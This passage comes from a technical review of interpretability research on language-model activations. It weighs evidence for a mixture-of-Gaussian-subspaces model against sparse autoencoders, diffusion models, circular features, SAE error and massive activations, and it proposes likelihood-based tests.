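Nearby components often shared a theme. Among 670 components from the 8,000-component MFAs, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. For example, separate components for happiness and surprise belonged to a neighbourhood of emotions. The rate for randomly chosen pairs would help to judge these numbers, but the pattern suggests that the components divide up larger continuous regions. If so, a boundary between two components may come from the fit rather than from a gap in the data.

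Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret. They wrote a reconstruction as a sum of pieces $v_i$ and calculated the interpretable pieces' share of the total length:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pieces judged interpretable. The score averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs over 50 activations per method. An MFA has only two pieces, the centre and the local offset, whereas an SAE needs an interpretable description for each of many features. The criteria also differed. For the MFA's offset, annotators judged whether an activation shared a concept with its neighbours in the component's subspace. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each feature's published description fitted the context. The score shows that an MFA gives a short, readable description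 of a token, but it leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses, so a coarse description can score well while omitting much of the token's information.

### Localization and steering

In localization tests, a researcher tries to find the part of an activation that holds a specific piece of information, then changes that part and checks whether the model's output changes accordingly. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks. In RAVEL, the information is an entity's continent, country or language. In MCQA, it is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

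For these tasks they trained new, much smaller MFAs on the benchmark's own data. They tried 25 and 50 components with ranks 10 and 20 for RAVEL, and 100 and 250 components with ranks 25 and 50 for MCQA, and reported the best combination. A learned mask then selected the useful centres and loadings. The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma. The last column shows distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples.

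| Task | PCA | SAE | Single factor analyzer | MFA, centres only | Full MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | same as MFA | 86 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | same as MFA | 64 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | same as MFA | 59 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 39 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

On RAVEL, the centres alone did as well as the full MFA, so the local subspaces added nothing. A single factor analyzer of the same rank also did as well, so one shared subspace was enough. These results show that an MFA can hold the information, but they give no reason to prefer a mixture of subspaces.

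The MCQA results support the mixture more strongly. Without its loadings, the MFA's accuracy fell from 80% to 39%, and a single factor analyzer reached only 35%. Results on Llama were similar, with 70.5% for the MFA and 34.8% for the single analyzer. Shafran and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need local structure.

The PCA results weaken this conclusion. PCA also uses one set of directions for all activations, yet it scored 77.9% in Gemma, close to the MFA, and 74.3% in Llama, higher than the MFA. The single factor analyzer had at most 50 loadings, while the smallest MFA for this task had 2,600 vectors to choose from. The single factor analyzer may therefore have failed because 50 global directions are too few, rather than because each region needs its own.

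The steering tests used the large MFAs. To steer a model towards a component's theme, Shafran and colleagues replaced the activation $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$, which moves it part of the way to the component's centre $\mu_k$. They tried 15 values of $\alpha$ on the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the theme. In Gemma, the median score for MFAs was about twice that for SAE features. In Llama it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. Using more components did not consistently help. Ordinary prompting and a supervised steering method did better than MFAs and SAEs.

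This kind of steering uses only the centres, so it doesn't test the subspaces or the Gaussian shape. Centres from plain K-means might work just as well.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested the subspaces more directly. They studied concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week, and fitted a shape to each concept. They then drew random points from each shape, moved the model's activations towards those points and had a language model score the output. If the shape is good, the output should be fluent and cover many different members of the concept. The overall score runs from 0 to 2.

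For Gemma-3-1B, the best-matching component of an MFA scored 1.40, compared with 0.99 for SAE features and 1.58 for a single factor analyzer. The single analyzer had an advantage because Appapogu and colleagues fitted it to activations for the concept itself, whereas they fitted the MFA to activations from general text. It is better seen as one well-chosen component than as an alternative to the mixture. A more informative baseline, which drew points in all directions around the concept's average activation without using a subspace, scored 1.39. An MFA component therefore did essentially no better than a well-placed centre in this model, although the same baseline did much worse in the other three models.

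MFA components were also unreliable. For days of the week, they scored between 1.34 and 1.55 in three models but only 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where a single factor analyzer scored 1.80.

Appapogu and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 16 and found that rank usually made little difference when the subspace had a suitable centre. Moving the centre to the origin lowered the scores in all four models. This is evidence against the zero means in Definition 1, though it concerns which points are useful for steering, not how activations are distributed.

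### Other fits

Few other researchers have fitted mixtures to activations, and none of them used the token representations of ordinary text. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines how a model's state changes over the course of a reasoning text. A linear model predicted about half the variance in these changes. The paper projects the prediction errors onto a few dimensions and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them. Four components scored best on two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters, and the paper interprets them as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or composing the answer. Because the mixture was fitted to prediction errors, this result doesn't show how many groups the activations themselves form.

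Subspace clustering is even rarer. Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies k-subspaces to Gemma-2-9B with 512 and 768 clusters, but it clusters dictionary directions instead of token activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains a small TopK SAE on activations for whole sentences and describes this as a subspace clustering method, but a sentence can use several directions at once, so the clusters can overlap.

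No one appears to have published a fit of zero-centred subspaces to a language model's token activations, which would be the closest test of Definition 1. There also appear to be no published comparisons of how the likelihood of held-out activations changes with the number of components or their rank. Shafran and colleagues trained their MFAs to maximise likelihood, but they report reconstruction error as the measure of fit on held-out text.

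Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, modelled the whole distribution without assuming a mixture. They trained a diffusion model, which generates examples by removing noise, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and another on those of Llama-3.1-8B. To judge the generated activations, they used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of two sets of vectors:

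$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2} \Sigma_2 \Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

For the smaller Llama model, the distance was 0.53 for the best diffusion model and 1.99 for activations reconstructed by an SAE. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart because of sampling error.

The Fréchet distance can't test a Gaussian mixture, because it is a distance between single Gaussians fitted to the two sets (*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, 2026). A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations should therefore score about 0.22, better than the diffusion model, even if its shape is wrong. In the GPT-2-sized example of Definition 1, the twelve-part mixture and a single round Gaussian have a Fréchet distance of exactly zero.

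### What a decisive test would measure

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the fitted density is accurate either. Suppose the points in a component form a thin ring in a plane. Projecting them onto the plane reproduces them perfectly, and a Gaussian in that plane can match their mean and covariance. But the Gaussian's density is highest at the centre of the ring, where there are no points.

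Likelihood would reveal the difference, because it is higher for models that give high probability to the places where activations occur. If the ring has a radius of 1.41 and a thickness (standard deviation) of 0.1, the correct density's log-likelihood is about 1.5 nats per point higher than the Gaussian's. The difference can be far larger for whole groups. In the GPT-2-sized example, the correct mixture's log-likelihood would be about 316 nats per token higher than a single Gaussian's, even though the Fréchet distance does not distinguish them.

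A single likelihood value is hard to interpret, so the useful quantity is the gap between models on documents that none of them has seen. Each comparison changes one assumption:

| Comparison on held-out documents | What a clear gain would show |
|---|---|
| A mixture against one Gaussian with a full covariance | The activations are not a single Gaussian cloud |
| A separate subspace for each component against one shared by all | Regions differ in their directions, as well as in their centres |
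| Free centres against centres at the origin | The zero means in Definition 1 are wrong |
| A flexible model, such as a diffusion model, against the best mixture | Structure remains that the mixture misses |

Varying the number of components matters as much as any of these comparisons. According to *Low-Rank Structured MMSE Channel Estimation with Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (2023), a paper on radio signals, an MFA with enough components can approximate any continuous density as closely as desired. It could cover a ring with short flat pieces, or a sparse sum with one component per common combination of features. A good fit with 32,000 components would therefore be weak evidence that 32,000 groups exist.

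If the activations form real groups, the held-out likelihood should rise until the model has enough components and then level off. If they are instead sparse sums with a huge number of possible combinations, the likelihood should keep rising until there is too little data per component. *ProPS* (2026) shows the first pattern in speaker embeddings, which are vectors that represent voices. The fit to held-out data improved with the number of Gaussians and stabilised at about 16 per group of similar speakers.

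A Gaussian mixture can be compared with a diffusion model because the mixture's best denoiser has an exact formula. Researchers could add the same noise to the same activations and measure how well each model removes it. For the smaller Llama model, Luo, Feng and colleagues estimate that the diffusion loss approaches a floor of 0.52 as training compute grows. They left out the first token of each document, which is sensible because massive activations occur there. If a mixture with a modest number of components came close to 0.52 on the same activations, that would be strong evidence for the mixture model.

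Samples provide another check. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of vectors through a similarity function $k$, called a kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real activations, and $y$ and $y'$ are samples from the fitted mixture. The result is the average similarity within the two sets minus the average similarity between them. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that, with a suitable kernel, this difference is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Applying the test within one component at a time could also distinguish a wrong Gaussian shape from a wrong number of groups.

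## Gaussian shape and independent noise put to the test

Under Definition 1, a token's coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution inside the token's own subspace and are independent noise outside it. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Histograms of activations

The most direct support for a Gaussian shape comes from *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024), which sets small activation values to zero to speed up models. The paper plots histograms of activations from three transformer blocks of Llama-3-8B, recorded at four points in each block as the model processed web text. The vectors entering the attention and MLP layers had roughly Gaussian values. Inside those layers, the values looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A Laplace variable is more than three standard deviations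 from its mean 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. All the histograms had a single peak near zero, and some of the activations had extreme outliers.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found much the same in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The hidden states before the MLP layers were roughly Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers, and so were the queries. They used this to decide which keys a model can delete from memory when it reads a long text. If future queries $q$ of width $d$ are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average unnormalised attention to a key $k$ has an exact formula:

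$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,q\cdot k/\sqrt d}\big] = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu\cdot k}{\sqrt d} + \frac{k^\top \Sigma k}{2d}\Big)$$

The predictions correlated strongly with the attention the keys later received. When the method deleted half the keys, Qwen3-8B's score on a long-context benchmark fell only from 95.3 to 94.7. But the formula requires the query to be Gaussian only along each key's direction. It also uses one Gaussian for all the queries, so its success supports a single Gaussian at least as much as a mixture.

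Both teams compared histograms with fitted curves by eye, and neither tried to explain the shapes. Liu and colleagues remark that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix produces a generalised Laplace distribution, but this effect would be far too small at realistic widths to explain the shapes. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is the average fourth power of the centred values divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution, but only 3.0015 for such a product at a width of 4,096.

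### Why most projections look Gaussian

A histogram of one coordinate shows the data projected onto one direction. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Most projections onto one direction are approximately Gaussian if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) estimates how close to Gaussian the projections are.

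For example, suppose points are drawn uniformly from the corners of a cube in 768 dimensions, where every coordinate is either 1 or −1. A histogram of any coordinate has just two spikes, nothing like a Gaussian. But a projection onto a random direction adds up 768 small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem its histogram is almost exactly a bell curve. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) offers this effect as an explanation for why Gaussians often fit data in one, two or three dimensions but rarely in many. The effect weakens as the dimension of the projection grows, so a good fit in 64 dimensions would be much stronger evidence of a Gaussian shape than a good histogram.

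In the GPT-2-sized example of Definition 1, the mixture is visibly non-Gaussian along a direction inside one of its twelve subspaces. The kurtosis there is 17.7, because one token in twelve has a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.04. But if the subspaces point in random directions, a typical coordinate of the pooled data has a kurtosis of about 3.04, so its histogram looks the same as that of a single Gaussian cloud, whose kurtosis is 3. The histogram for a sparse sum of many features could look the same too.

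The theorem covers most directions but not all, and a model's own coordinates aren't random directions. In the residual stream they may behave much like random ones, apart from a few with outliers. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so these coordinates differ from random directions, which may partly explain the Laplacian shapes there. Residual-stream activations could still be Gaussian, but their histograms would probably be bell-shaped even if they weren't.

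### Circles and the Gaussian assumption

Better evidence comes from directions chosen because they carry a known feature. Wang and colleagues support a union of subspaces by citing the circles for weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues found by clustering SAE directions. But Engels and colleagues were looking for irreducible features, which no rotation and shift can split into independent parts, and a Gaussian can always be split this way.

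Any Gaussian covariance matrix becomes diagonal in the right coordinates. If the variances along the new axes are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, the density of the centred coordinates is

$$p(a) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}\Big) = \prod_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{a_i^2}{2\lambda_i}\Big)$$

Coordinates are independent if their joint density is a product of one factor per coordinate. For this reason, Engels and colleagues give the normal distribution as their example of a separable feature. Definition 1 needs no rotation because all the signal variances are already equal.

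The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and 1 or −1 when the first is 0. The circles therefore support the claim that low-dimensional subspaces exist but contradict the claim that coefficients inside them are Gaussian.

There are two possible ways around this. The first is to let the circles vary in radius. In a round two-dimensional Gaussian, all angles are equally likely and the radius varies, so a ring with the right spread of radii would be a Gaussian. The weekdays don't fit this description, because Engels and colleagues found that they cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

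The second is that a circle takes up only two dimensions of a much larger subspace, which might be Gaussian as a whole. But a distribution is jointly Gaussian only if its projection onto every plane is Gaussian, including the plane of the weekdays. Including tokens that aren't weekdays makes the fit worse. Suppose one token in a thousand is a weekday and the others are at zero in this plane. The kurtosis along a line in the plane is 1.5 for the ring alone, but 1,500 for all the tokens. A Gaussian could still be a useful approximation if such planes are rare, but the search did not establish how common irreducible features are.

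### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate shape in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To predict them, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens.

Averaging the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 mean vectors, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among them. The means form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The curve is one-dimensional, since a single number determines the position on it, but it bends through six dimensions. Ten sparse features cover its length, with two or three active at a time.

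Removing the subspace noticeably worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. Another test used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. Replacing the prompt's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the average position for a different character count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The model stores the count along a rippled curve, although a linear probe, which reads the count as a weighted sum of coordinates, explained 98.5% of the count's variance. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would work badly because 150 clearly separated positions would need very large differences in vector length, while a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable at similar lengths. In their simulation, points on a six-dimensional sphere that attract their neighbours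 and repel all others settled into a similar curve. Other ordered quantities, such as dates and colours, have similar shapes, so this kind of curvature may be common.

Individual tokens follow the curve less closely than the averages do. Probes that predict the exact count were typically off by five characters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounted for 69% of the variance in another model's token representations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Some of the scatter around the curve could well be Gaussian, but the curve itself isn't, because all six coordinates depend on the same count.

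### Covering a curve with small Gaussians

A mixture can use several components for one feature. Shafran and colleagues describe nonlinear concepts this way, as neighbourhoods of nearby Gaussians that each cover a small, nearly flat piece.

Suppose N elongated Gaussians cover a circle of radius 1, each lying along an arc with a half-angle of $\varphi = \pi/N$. The typical distance between an arc and the straight line that fits it best is

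$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\varphi^2}{\sqrt{45}} \approx \frac{1.47}{N^2}$$

Covering a single circle takes few Gaussians. An error of 0.01 requires 13, and an error ten times smaller requires only about three times as many.

The cost grows quickly when a token lies on several circles at once. A mixture component describes the whole vector, so the mixture needs a component for every combination of pieces:

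| Allowed error | One circle | Two circles at once | Four circles at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 169 | 28,561 |
| 0.001 | 39 | 1,521 | 2,313,441 |

Shafran and colleagues' largest mixtures had 32,000 components, and representing four circles with an error of 0.01 would use nearly all of them. A model that adds contributions from separate subspaces would need only 4 × 13 = 52 pieces.

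A mixture with one component per day may be a natural choice for weekdays, but the days aren't entirely separate. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the representations shifted towards the previous and the next day, respectively. Seven components would have to stretch along the circle or leave gaps between the days.

Definition 1 doesn't allow this solution anyway, because the solution needs components with different centres and Definition 1 centres them all on the origin. A Gaussian centred on the origin is densest there and equally dense at opposite points of the circle, so no collection of such Gaussians could represent Monday without giving equal probability to the opposite point.

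### What sparse decompositions leave out

The noise assumption is harder to test, because no one knows in advance which part of an activation is noise. A natural candidate is the SAE error, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If activations contained independent noise, much of it should end up in this error. The SAE error differs from the noise in Definition 1, though, which includes everything outside a single subspace.

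*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error of published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It cites an earlier finding that widening an SAE reduces its error only down to a floor. The researchers who found this suggested that activations might contain denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, that SAEs can't learn.

Linear models trained to predict the SAE error from the original activation were tested on 97,000 other activations. They explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE and layer, and about half in typical cases. They explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

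The first of these results is weaker evidence against the noise assumption than it seems. An activation includes its own noise, so even independent noise can be partly predicted from the activation. In the GPT-2-sized example, a linear model could predict 31% of the variance in independent noise, which is within the range that Engels, Smith and Tegmark report.

The second result is harder to reconcile with Definition 1, in which every vector $x$ is as likely as its opposite, $-x$. Because the two have equally long noise, a linear model of the coordinates would explain 0% of the variance in the noise's length. The noise energy would also vary little, with a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean. In real models, some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct than others, and a small SAE's error on a token is a good predictor of a much larger SAE's error on it.

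The same argument applies to the activations themselves, without any SAE. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear model could predict the squared length of an activation almost perfectly, whereas under Definition 1 it should again explain 0% of the variance. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so unusual first tokens can't explain the result. The result is strong evidence against symmetry around the origin, but not against Gaussians in general, because a Gaussian centred far from the origin, or a mixture with free centres, could also have squared lengths that a linear model predicts well. Engels, Smith and Tegmark interpret the result as support for a sum of many nearly perpendicular features, each of which adds to the squared length when it is active.

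### Does the unexplained part matter?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark split the error into the part that a linear model can predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider with the number of active features held fixed. A slower but more accurate way of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error.

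This constant remainder is the best candidate for noise. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is small, and the nonlinear error evidently has some structure too. SAEs on earlier components of the network predicted 4% to 14% of it. The original SAE's own output predicted 50%, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark warn that this number may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly defined by that output.

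One experiment tested whether the error matters to the model by replacing activations in Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which made its predictions worse, and then adding back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If the nonlinear error were noise that the model ignores, restoring it should have made little difference.

An objection is that any change to an activation might harm a model that never saw such activations in training. Engels, Smith and Tegmark discuss earlier experiments in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions did more harm than random changes of the same size, but no more than equally large changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Losing the SAE error therefore seems to do about as much harm as losing the same amount of ordinary information. This agrees with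 Huang and Hahn's result that a subspace with 4% of the variance can strongly affect GPT-2's answers.

### Massive activations

The outliers in the histograms, known as massive activations, can distort both SAEs and Gaussian fits. Early MLP layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan examined ten models and found that massive activations caused the first principal component to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer.

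An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing this one direction. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of the total variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The usual score, based on total variance, thus understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

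Massive activations also affect which features seem important. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. It can use one feature that points along it, or several whose sideways components cancel. Removing one of these several features breaks the cancellation and damages the activation, so the feature looks important even though another training run would find a different set.

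When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The error in the remaining variance fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. The massive activations therefore caused most of the instability, but most of the reconstruction error had other causes.

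A few such values can also ruin a Gaussian fit. Suppose ordinary tokens have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and one token in a hundred is shifted by 3,660 units along one direction. That direction then holds 97% of the variance, about the same share as in Llama-3.1-8B. A single Gaussian fitted to all the tokens has a standard deviation of 364 along it, although 99% of the tokens have a standard deviation of 1. The shifted tokens lie ten of the fitted standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian would produce a token that far out only about once in 10^23. The fit's log-likelihood is about 5.8 nats per token lower than the correct distribution's in this direction alone.

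A mixture with free centres can model the shifted tokens by adding one component for them. The mixture in Definition 1 can't do this because its centres are all fixed at the origin and its signal variances are all fixed at 1. Even with a more flexible mixture, much of the apparent gain over a single Gaussian could come from separating these few tokens from the rest.

Researchers can avoid this by removing the affected tokens before fitting, but leaving out the first token of each text isn't always enough. It worked in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the dominant direction still held 99.7% of the variance. Filtering activations by length is more reliable. For a public set of SAEs on Qwen models, Delisle and Tan tried removing activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median, and each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and nearly all of the distortion. Since the three cutoffs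 removed almost the same number, very few activations are between 5 and 20 times the median length, so the outliers are a separate group of tokens rather than the tail of a single distribution.
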